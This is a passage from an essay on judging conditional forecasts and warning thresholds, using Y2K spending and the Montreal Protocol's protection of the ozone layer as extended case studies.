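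One person would state the probability under each response, and another would decide how high the risk must be to justify action. That threshold depends on whose interests count, so in a democracy the person who sets it should answer to the public.

American tornado forecasters both estimate the danger and decide whether it is high enough to issue a warning, so the public hears the decision but not the probability behind it. People have different thresholds for taking shelter, because someone with a basement can get there in a minute, while someone in a mobile home has to leave and find another building.

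Changing the warning threshold also makes it hard to tell whether forecasts have improved. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes what happened when forecasters raised their threshold. Their skill hadn't changed, but false alarms fell, and they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that such a change may do little to reduce casualties overall, because false alarms and warning times had about equally large effects on casualties.

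The freezing-weather experiment supports giving people the probability. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, adding the probability to the advice improved people's decisions more than reducing false alarms did, and made people more likely to follow the advice.

Concerns about trust can then affect the threshold instead of the forecast. Roulston and Smith (2004) extend the cost–loss rule to people who follow fewer warnings when more of them are false. They find that the best threshold can be higher than the cost–loss ratio.

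Suppose an office warns households along a river, each of which can spend 2 units on protection to avoid a loss of 10. The office would usually warn when the chance of a flood is above 20%, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss. The chance is 25% on 40 days and 80% on another 10. Protection saves a household an average of 0.5 units on each 25% day and 6 units on each 80% day. If every household heeded the warnings, warning on all 50 days would save each one 80 units, and warning only on the 80% days would save 60.

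But if the office warns on all 50 days, 64% of its warnings are false, compared with 20% if it warns on only ten. If households obey half of the warnings when there are 50 and 90% when there are ten, warning on all 50 days saves 40 units and warning on ten saves 54, so the office should raise its threshold. It should keep the lower threshold if households would obey more than 67.5% of the frequent warnings. Either way, the office can publish its honest 25% forecast, and households with cheaper protection or more to lose can still act on it.

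Forecasters may still care what happens even when the jobs are separated. Someone who believes the default risk is 10%, but badly wants the safeguard, may announce 13% to push the forecast over the ministry's threshold. The ministry can make this harder by collecting forecasts from several people before it reveals the cost of the safeguard, so that they don't know what figure they need to reach. It can also pay them for being more accurate than each other and ask what each would gain from the purchase. A determined advocate could still announce 100%, but the ministry could compare that figure with the others and ask for the evidence behind it before deciding.

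## The year 2000 computer problem: a warning that worked or a false alarm

During the 1990s, experts warned that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the experts exaggerated the danger, because the new year would have been quiet in either case, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Some people who fear AI see Y2K (short for "year 2000") as a catastrophe that the world avoided by acting in time, while sceptics such as Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, compare today's fears about AI to the fears about Y2K.

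The argument often treats three questions as one: whether the fault was real, whether it would have caused a chain of failures across the economy, and whether all the spending was worthwhile. Someone can accept that the fault was real but doubt the chain of failures, or believe in both and still think that the last part of the spending was wasted.

### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had very little storage, so they usually wrote years with two digits, such as 65 for 1965. Few of them expected their programs to survive until 2000, when the year would become 00 and many computers would treat it as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that this mattered because software sorts, compares and subtracts dates. Someone born in 1965 would turn 35 in 2000, but the computer would calculate an age of 00 − 65 = −65.

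Some failures came before 2000. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year, 1888, was recorded as "88".

Each repair was fairly simple. Programmers could store all four digits of the year, or they could use a shortcut described in The Conversation and have the computer read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. Finding every date was the hard part. A bank might have more than 50,000 programs that passed dates to one another, so changing the format in one meant changing it in others.

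Some programmers had also used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, and others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. The most alarming uncertainty was how many embedded systems (the small computers inside lifts, factory equipment and power stations) used dates.

### Forecasts with and without conditions

The Canadian programmer Peter de Jager drew wide attention to the problem in 1993 with an article in *Computerworld*, which the magazine headlined "Doomsday 2000". He wrote that the fault would cost billions of dollars and called it a catastrophe. In Columbia Engineering's collection of interviews, he says he was trying to make people test their own systems.

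Many later warnings were conditional. In 1998 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that many essential federal systems would not be ready "unless progress improves dramatically", in a passage that the Co-Intelligence Institute reproduces. Thomas (1998), in *Year 2000*, told companies that fixing the problem would be either their largest project ever or their last. In 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations backed, warned of catastrophic shutdowns of industrial equipment if owners did not repair certain controllers. All described a default risk, or something close to one.

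Other forecasts were vaguer about what people would do. Woudhuysen recounts in *Y2K; or, Remembering one of the Great IT Panics* that the economist Edward Yardeni said Y2K could cause a world recession. Some survivalists and religious groups expected civilisation to collapse whatever anyone did. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) declined to predict what would happen on 1 January 2000, writing, "The data simply does not exist."

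By November 1999 most of the repairs were done, and officials expected little disruption in the United States. John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K work, expected the power, telephone, financial and main transport systems to cope, although "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999)). President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. The US Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* forecast at most a temporary effect on economic growth. De Jager was so confident that he spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London.

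These forecasts were accurate, and they didn't contradict the earlier warnings, because the condition had changed. But forecasters were much less confident about countries that had started late. On 8 November a British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but this precaution turned out to be unnecessary.

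### What the repairs cost

Nobody kept a common set of accounts, so the estimates vary widely. Most of those in the table come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Koskinen gave his figure in an interview in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), and the British figure is from *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* in Computer Weekly.

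| Where | Estimated spending | Who made or published the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States | $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, a technology consultancy |
| Britain | £20 billion | Computer Weekly |
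| World | $200 billion | Koskinen |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

Koskinen estimated worldwide spending at $200 billion by assuming that the United States had spent about half of the total. He described early estimates of $300–600 billion as "pretty much guesses". The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (March 2000) put the total at nearly £400 billion, then more than $600 billion.

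The totals also include new equipment that organisations would have bought anyway. Koskinen thought that federal agencies had replaced old systems rather than repaired them in 20–25% of cases. If an agency bought a $100 million system two years early and interest rates were 5%, buying early cost it about $9 million, but the whole $100 million could appear in the Y2K accounts.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

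The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote newspaper articles before 2000 that doubted the danger. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems but that most of the money was wasted.

His main evidence comes from countries and organizations that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored it, and many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries also made few preparations. All of them had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January.

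Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this during 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their accounting software was already handling the new dates. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

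This is a good argument against a wave of accounting failures, though the absence of critical failures in 1999 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the expected number that year had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and Quiggin's ratio would imply about six in 2000. More importantly, the argument doesn't cover machines that would fail only when their clocks reached the new year. Gartner itself expected a spike in failures in embedded systems then.

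Quiggin also argues that sensible engineers would not have made those machines depend on the correct date, because a device that did would fail whenever someone changed its battery and the date was reset.

The experience of 1999 also came after several years of repairs, so it could show that organisations didn't need to do much more, but not that the earlier repairs had been unnecessary. Thomas drew a similar conclusion. By late 1999 he was fairly confident because failures weren't increasing, although he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water.

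#### Fix on failure

Quiggin's alternative was to repair the few systems that had to run continuously, such as those on aircraft, and to "fix on failure" everywhere else, which meant repairing a system only after it broke. People deal with most software faults by fixing on failure.

The cost–loss rule shows when checking in advance is worthwhile. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, so roughly 0.4% of the total were faulty. Assuming the checks found every fault, they were worthwhile only if a failure cost more than 250 times as much as a check. A failure may well have cost Kraft that much, because it would have had to destroy any food it couldn't be sure was properly cooked.

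It was very unlikely to be true of office microwave ovens. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls serving on the board of a government organisation that mainly wrote reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates. The recommended precautions still included checking the microwaves.

Quiggin attributes such excesses to how people assign blame. A manager who skipped the checks would save the organisation some money but risk a lawsuit if anything failed, while checking everything carried almost no risk. If no failures followed, people could credit the checks. Quiggin thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries, particularly the United States, spent so much.

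### The case for the repairs

The strongest evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests. In 1997 the car maker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999 and let them run. The security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate wages stopped working. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the British defence ministry identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and found that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work.

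According to the same document, the tax authority spent £30 million on repairs, and a failure could have cost it up to ten times as much. If a failure would have cost the full £300 million, the repairs were worth making if they removed a risk of more than 10%. Given how many faulty systems the defence ministry found, the risk could easily have been that high.

On 31 December 1996, a small date error shut down the whole system at an aluminium plant, damaging equipment and delaying production. The plant's software subtracted the number of days that had passed that year from 366 and accepted only positive results, but on the 366th day of a leap year the result was zero. Staff at a sister plant with the same software heard about the failure in time and avoided it by switching to manual control. This case counts against Quiggin's argument that leap years had never caused serious trouble. But it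 also shows fix on failure working well at the second plant, where staff could learn from the shutdown at the first.

Other faults survived until 2000. At a hospital in Sheffield, a Y2K fault led to wrong results in 150 prenatal screening tests for Down's syndrome. The hospital told women at high risk that their risk was low. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Fix on failure works only when a failure is obvious and someone can repair it before it does much harm. It could not have protected these women, because nobody noticed the error for four months.

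Most of the known failures were much less serious. The Senate committee listed hundreds, including a one-day delay to $50 million of American health insurance payments, a fault in a military satellite system and 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that of the failures discussed at a conference of Y2K managers that January, 80% were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly.

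The fault was real, but defenders of the spending have a harder time explaining why people who made few repairs had so little trouble.

#### Why the late starters escaped

Part of the explanation is that repairs became much cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that fixing business software cost $1–2 per line of code in 1996, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few cents because automatic tools became very good at correcting code.

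Late starters also knew which systems to check. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. Experts had expected them to be at risk but found, after about a year of testing, that they didn't have a problem, so nobody who started later had to test them. In mid-1999 the American chemical industry and its regulator published a list of the systems at risk in chemical plants, with instructions for fixing them.

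Others didn't need to do the work themselves, because software companies sent corrected versions to customers around the world, including many who had never asked about Y2K. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most concern in power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a few companies could help a very large number of users.

Umpleby gives a similar explanation for Italy. Multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and suppliers, but apparently nobody told the government. When its Y2K coordinator began asking the utilities about their progress, they said they had already fixed the problem.

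Finally, many countries depended less on computers. Much of their power and telephone equipment used gauges and manual controls that worked regardless of the date.

Quiggin accepts this last explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that if old software was the problem, countries with older computers should have had more trouble. If Italy escaped by using other countries' work, he asks, why didn't Australia do the same?

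Australia might have saved money by waiting. But not every country could have waited, because somebody had to test the lifts and write the repair tools first. Large organisations also needed to start early. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still making repairs in mid-1999, and Koskinen thought the major banks would never have finished if they had started only that year.

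### Countries as a natural experiment

Both sides treat the comparison between countries as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who receives a treatment. The treatment is repair, and the outcome is the amount of disruption. To measure the effect of repair this way, we would need countries that faced similar risks, kept reliable records of what had been repaired, reported failures equally well, and did not benefit from each other's repairs. The Y2K comparison does not fully meet any of these four conditions.

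Countries that depended most on computers had the most reason to repair them, so the biggest spenders would have had more failures than others if nobody had acted. The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to allow for this by adjusting each country's spending for its number of automated systems. The adjusted figures still ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of about 160, so having fewer computers can't be the whole explanation. Cheaper repairs could account for much of the rest. If the price fell from $1 a line to three cents, and Sweden paid the higher price and Bulgaria the lower, Bulgaria could have done about a fifth as much repair work per system as Sweden.

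The record of repairs was also poor. The Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reported early in 1999 that it was very hard to get acceptable assessments from foreign countries. Anyone who looked only at government programmes would have counted Italy as largely unrepaired, although foreign companies had helped repair its utilities. Some countries set their computers' clocks back, which kept the computers running without repairs. Others put extra staff on duty or switched to manual control.

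Reports of failures were also unreliable. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they could quietly fix.

The most serious problem is that one user's repairs can also protect others. Suppose 20% of firms would lose their accounts if nobody repaired anything. Half the firms pay for repairs, and their software supplier sends the corrected program to all its customers, so the failure rate falls to 1% in both halves. Comparing the two halves would suggest that the repairs did nothing, when they saved 19% of all the firms from losing their accounts.

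However, the comparison does help show how much one more repair was worth after everyone else had made theirs. Small firms and schools that did nothing shared a power supply, a banking system and much of their software with organisations that had spent heavily. Since these small firms and schools had little trouble, others like them probably gained little from paying for their own checks. This supports Quiggin's advice to small firms, but not the claim that banks and utilities could have done without repairs.

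The late starters are also better evidence of who forecast well than the United States is. Suppose someone who thought repairs were essential gave Italy a 50% chance of serious disruption, and a sceptic gave it 5%. The sceptic then gave a quiet new year a 95% chance, so Italy's quiet new year favours the sceptic by 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. A quiet new year in the well-prepared United States would hardly favour either, because both expected it. Still, some of the defenders' explanations date from before the new year. By November 1999, American embassies had learned from multinational companies that foreign utilities were in good shape, and the US government decided not to evacuate its citizens.

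#### Evidence that could have settled it

Unlike most warnings, the Y2K warning could be tested. An organisation could copy an unrepaired system, set the clock forward and watch what happened, as Chrysler did with a whole plant. The ministry in the running example has no similar way to see what would happen in a year without its safeguard.

If governments had tested a random sample of unrepaired systems this way, they could have estimated how many would fail, how badly and for how long. They could also have compared firms that had repaired a piece of software with firms that used it unrepaired, and asked both to record failures and costs in the same way. For systems that could safely fail, they could have chosen by lottery which to leave unrepaired.

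Quiggin notes that governments made little attempt to evaluate the work even afterwards. Australia officially estimated its total spending at A$12 billion, but the 17-page report on its programme did not compare costs and benefits.

### Whether failures would have cascaded

The most frightening forecast was that failures would spread through the networks connecting power stations, telephones and banks. Tests on single systems could not have settled this. Researchers would have needed a model of what would happen without the repairs, like the models atmospheric scientists later built for the ozone layer.

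Koskinen gave the strongest official version of this forecast shortly after the new year. He said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, payrolls would have failed, and some telephone and power systems would have gradually deteriorated.

The financial part is plausible. Banks calculate interest and payments from dates, and they had spent years correcting millions of lines of code. Had they instead waited for systems to fail before fixing them, many banks would probably have had failures at around the same time and competed for the same programmers, which would have slowed repairs. But nobody has shown how long the disruption would have lasted or how far it would have spread.

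The evidence for a collapse of power and water supplies is much weaker. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. According to the Senate committee, an analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001%. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion, so the expected number of failures fell from around a billion to a few hundred thousand. A "failure" often meant that a machine gave its operators the wrong information rather than stopping.

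Operators were also good at working around faults. Umpleby reports that some electrical equipment failed on New Year's Eve, but demand was low and other plants supplied the power. In Russia and Ukraine, engineers ran coal, oil and gas power stations by hand because their automatic controls had Y2K faults. Operators might have coped less well with many more failures at once. Still, the forecast of a general infrastructure collapse was probably wrong even as a forecast of what would have happened without preventive work, because it greatly overestimated how many machines depended on the date.

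### Whether the last part of the spending was worth it

A programme can be worth its total cost and still include a lot of waste. Suppose a company spends 60 units repairing its payroll and billing systems, which prevents an expected loss of 500. It then spends 40 units checking its fax machines, which prevents an expected loss of 1. The programme prevents expected losses of about five times its cost, but the company would have been 39 units better off without the fax machine checks.

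IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion, as Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. That is 22% of IDC's estimate of total spending, whereas Quiggin thinks most of the spending was wasted. IDC put US overspending at up to $41 billion, including $2.7 billion in pay for staff who sat idle in command centres over the new year (*Execs back Y2K spending all the way*). But IDC based its estimates on comparisons with countries that had spent less, so they have all the weaknesses of the natural experiment. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology.

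Koskinen said that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew believed it could have done as well with half the money. These companies knew their own systems best, but their managers had a reason to defend what they had spent. The government council that Koskinen chaired gave some support to the false-alarm view. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K failures, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The council concluded that most such problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone.

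Some of the work that found nothing was worth doing. When testing began, nobody knew whether lifts were safe, and one thorough investigation could spare thousands of building owners the expense of their own. Once the results were public, testing the same model of lift again was worth very little. Organisations had good reason to investigate widely in 1997 and 1998, but much less reason to keep checking ordinary equipment in the second half of 1999. Nobody knows how much they spent on those late checks, because the accounts don't separate them from the repairs that kept the banks running.

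## The ozone layer: checking a warning against a modelled alternative

Two chemists warned of damage to the ozone layer in 1974, and governments agreed to act in 1987. Atmospheric scientists have since used computer models to estimate what would have happened without that agreement. They can attempt this because the same chemical reactions happen whatever governments decide. Nobody can similarly reconstruct how the world economy would have fared without the Y2K repairs.

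### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. The ozone in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are artificial gases that companies sold for use in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They hardly react with anything, so they are safe to handle but also last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

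There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. A single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

In 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy it. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), they predicted that CFCs could reduce stratospheric ozone by 7% to 13% over the next 100 years. The forecast was conditional on people continuing to release the gases.

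CFCs also stay in the air for a long time. CFC-12, one of the two most common, has an average lifetime of about a century, so roughly 60% of any release is still there 50 years later. A government could lift a mistaken restriction on CFCs within a year or two, but if it wrongly allowed them, it could do nothing about the gas already in the air.

### A decade of changing estimates

The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, repeatedly estimated how much ozone would eventually disappear if people kept releasing CFCs at about the same rate.

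| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimate more than doubled in three years and then fell by about four-fifths over the next five. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the 1979 panel expected half of the loss within 30 years, and that a British government report from the same period described the subject as too poorly understood for such estimates to mean much.

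The estimates changed because chemists were still measuring how fast the reactions went. The Los Angeles Times (1986) counted at least 192 chemical reactions and another 48 driven by sunlight, and reported that scientists had only recently measured most of their rates accurately. By coincidence, most of the new measurements lowered the expected loss. Rowland complained that the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers" to justify continued production.

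Reason points out that by 1984 the Academy thought the total amount of ozone might increase. But people were also adding methane and carbon dioxide to the air, which can both offset some of the damage from chlorine, and all the Academy's estimates for CFCs alone showed a loss. Some modellers also warned in 1984 that the loss would accelerate if CFC emissions kept growing, which estimates based on constant emissions didn't take into account.

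Governments disagreed about whether to wait for better numbers. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* describes how American agencies moved in 1976 and 1977 to end the use of CFCs in most spray cans, although the Academy had advised going more slowly. The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulation.

### The hole that the models missed

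In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted anything like this decline, and the scientists had at first suspected their instruments. Satellite data then confirmed a region of very low ozone about the size of the continental United States.

The models had covered reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. During the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong wind called the polar vortex traps extremely cold air, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from fairly harmless compounds into forms that sunlight easily breaks apart. When the sun returns in spring, it frees the chlorine, which destroys most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. Molina and Rowland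 were right about the cause, but neither they nor the Academy had foreseen where the worst damage would occur or how quickly.

Scoring the Academy's four estimates against later measurements would favour the 1984 estimate for the wrong reasons. It is the closest to recent ozone levels outside the polar regions, which have been roughly 2% below their level before 1980. It assumed that people would go on releasing CFCs, but they almost stopped, and it came from models without the cloud reactions. The 1970 temperature projection similarly succeeded because two errors cancelled.

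### What governments knew in 1987

While diplomats negotiated limits on CFCs, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the future with and without such limits. In its 1987 risk assessment, the agency estimated that if CFC use kept growing, there would be more than 150 million additional cases of skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Most skin cancers are easy to treat, but the agency expected these additional cases to cause more than three million deaths.

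The President's Council of Economic Advisers also studied the question during the negotiations. It concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the limits would cost, whether one used the EPA's cost estimates or the industry's.

The EPA published its full cost–benefit analysis in 1988, after countries had signed the Montreal Protocol. The analysis gives US costs and benefits in 1985 dollars. The figures here are rounded.

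| Policy | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 16% | 50% | – | – |
| The United States acts alone | 10% | 49% | $1.4 trillion | $21 billion |
| Montreal Protocol | 2% | 1% | $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |

This is the kind of conditional forecast that the ministry in the running example needed. It also shows why the Americans wanted a treaty. If they had acted alone, they would have avoided more than a third of the loss projected for 2050 but almost none of the loss projected for 2100.

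Under the cost–loss rule, the decision depended little on the exact forecast. Dividing the $21 billion cost by the $3.6 trillion loss gives about 0.6%. The Protocol would therefore have been worth its cost to the United States even if there had been only a 1% chance that the projection without controls was right and a 99% chance that CFCs did no harm.

Critics could fairly question the size of the benefits, because much of the total came from putting a money value on the deaths of people not yet born, and economists disagree about how much to discount harm in the distant future. But the estimated benefits were about 170 times the costs, so they would have to be overstated by about that factor to reverse the conclusion. The Academy's highest and lowest estimates of ozone loss differed by a factor of only about eight.

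#### A treaty that governments could tighten

Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it over about a decade. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

The treaty also required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. After a review, governments could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. If they couldn't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority could adopt the new limits, provided that it accounted for at least half of the consumption of those chemicals. The new limits would bind every member without further ratification.

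The Montreal Protocol Scientific Assessment Panel delivered its first review in 1989. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The negotiators of 1987 could therefore leave open whether the eventual ozone loss would be 2% or 16%, as long as they had enough evidence to justify a first cut and a way to change the limits when they knew more.

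### Reconstructing the world without the Protocol

Scientists call the alternative future without controls the "world avoided". To simulate it, they divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. For each part of the grid, a computer calculates how the wind moves the gases, how much sunlight reaches them and how fast they react, then repeats the calculation for the next short time step.

The researchers then run the model with actual CFC emissions and compare the results with measured ozone. A model that can't reproduce the Antarctic hole, for example, isn't a sound basis for estimating what more chlorine would have done.

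Finally, researchers run the model again with the emissions they would expect without a treaty. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the treaty. Climate researchers did the reverse when they adjusted old temperature projections for the emissions that actually occurred.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated the ozone layer in a world that never restricted CFCs. They assumed that production of CFCs and similar chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. At that rate, production in 2065 would be ten times what it was in 1987. In the simulation, the polar ozone holes last all year, and the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980.

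The model included the effects of ozone loss on temperatures and winds. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it cools the stratosphere and changes the winds. In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays about constant until 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2065, the simulated midday summer sun in a city such as Washington can burn skin in about five minutes.

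In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) examined what the treaty had achieved by 2013. They used each year's actual weather so they could compare the real ozone layer with a simulated one under the same conditions.

In the simulation, the Antarctic hole is 40% larger by 2013. The loss over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live, more than doubles to about 15%. The very cold winter of 2011 also produces a deep hole over the Arctic, with less than 120 Dobson units of ozone. A Dobson unit measures how much ozone is overhead, and scientists usually call anything below 220 units an ozone hole.

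Paul Young and colleagues extended the method to plants in 2021. Strong ultraviolet light damages plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. The team calculated that without the Protocol, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide in the air would add 0.5°C to 1°C of global warming, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

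#### How far to trust the simulations

The simulations rely on the same theory of the chemistry as the original warning, so they aren't fully independent of it. But since 1974 scientists have tested that theory by measuring the reactions in laboratories, flying instruments through the Antarctic ozone hole, and watching how the ozone layer responded as chlorine rose and then fell.

These tests support the results for 2013 more strongly than those for 2065. Chipperfield and colleagues added a moderate amount of chlorine to weather that really occurred, whereas Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere unlike any that scientists have observed. all-geo's *It's official* notes that the Newman model also left out the effect of the extra CFCs on sea temperatures, and some effects of the stronger ultraviolet light on the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. The exact year in which tropical ozone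 collapses, for instance, therefore deserves little weight.

A simulation can show the effect of a given amount of chlorine but not how much people would have released, so the 3% growth rate is a separate assumption. With growth of 1% a year, production would only have doubled by 2065 instead of increasing tenfold, and the damage would have come later. Without a treaty, some countries might also have restricted CFCs once their citizens noticed the harm.

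Experts on the chemistry had no special ability to predict the politics. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Protocol to work so well and had been "pretty naive about the politics". His pessimism would have made an unconditional forecast of the ozone layer less accurate, but it didn't affect a calculation of what would happen with or without controls.

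### The recovery so far

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

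Those dates are also conditional forecasts, and one of their conditions may not hold. The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because governments assumed that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the delay could last up to a decade, which would push full recovery into the 2070s.

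The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was small, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Scientists estimate that with as much chlorine as in 2000, the 2025 hole would have been over a million square miles larger, and the 2026 hole one to two million. By these estimates, the treaty reduced the hole in both years, although the area alone would suggest that it failed in 2026.

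### Whether cheap substitutes did the work

One objection is that the forecasts had little influence and governments acted because replacing CFCs was cheap. If companies would have switched to other chemicals anyway, the simulations also overestimate the treaty's effect.

The history of the substitutes doesn't fit the second claim well. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. In 1989, two years after the signing, fifteen CFC producers were still sponsoring a joint study of whether the alternatives were safe and environmentally acceptable. The replacements generally cost more than CFCs, so companies had little reason to switch unless they expected limits, an expectation the forecasts helped create.

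The first claim is partly right. Low costs made it possible to act on such uncertain forecasts. If the Protocol had cost the United States 100 times as much, or $2.1 trillion, the break-even probability would have risen from 0.6% to nearly 60%. Governments would then have needed to know whether the EPA's projection was more likely right than wrong, and they could not have learned that from the Academy's changing estimates. The ozone case therefore supports acting on a rough forecast when protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, but it gives much less support to expensive precautions.

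### Whether the hole did the work

Another objection is that the Antarctic hole, rather than any forecast, persuaded governments to act. The hole already existed, and people could see it on satellite maps.

The order of events counts partly against this. The United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before scientists announced the hole, and governments signed a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the announcement. But that agreement did not limit CFCs, and governments agreed to binding limits only after the hole was known.

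Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had not influenced the terms of the Protocol. Nobody had yet established its cause, and some scientists thought that changes in the wind might explain it. Aircraft measurements in August and September 1987 provided the decisive evidence that chlorine was the cause, because ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. The researchers announced these results about two weeks after the signing. Still, the hole had been in the news for two years, and it probably added to the pressure on governments.

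In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then agreed, in 1990 and 1992, to end production.

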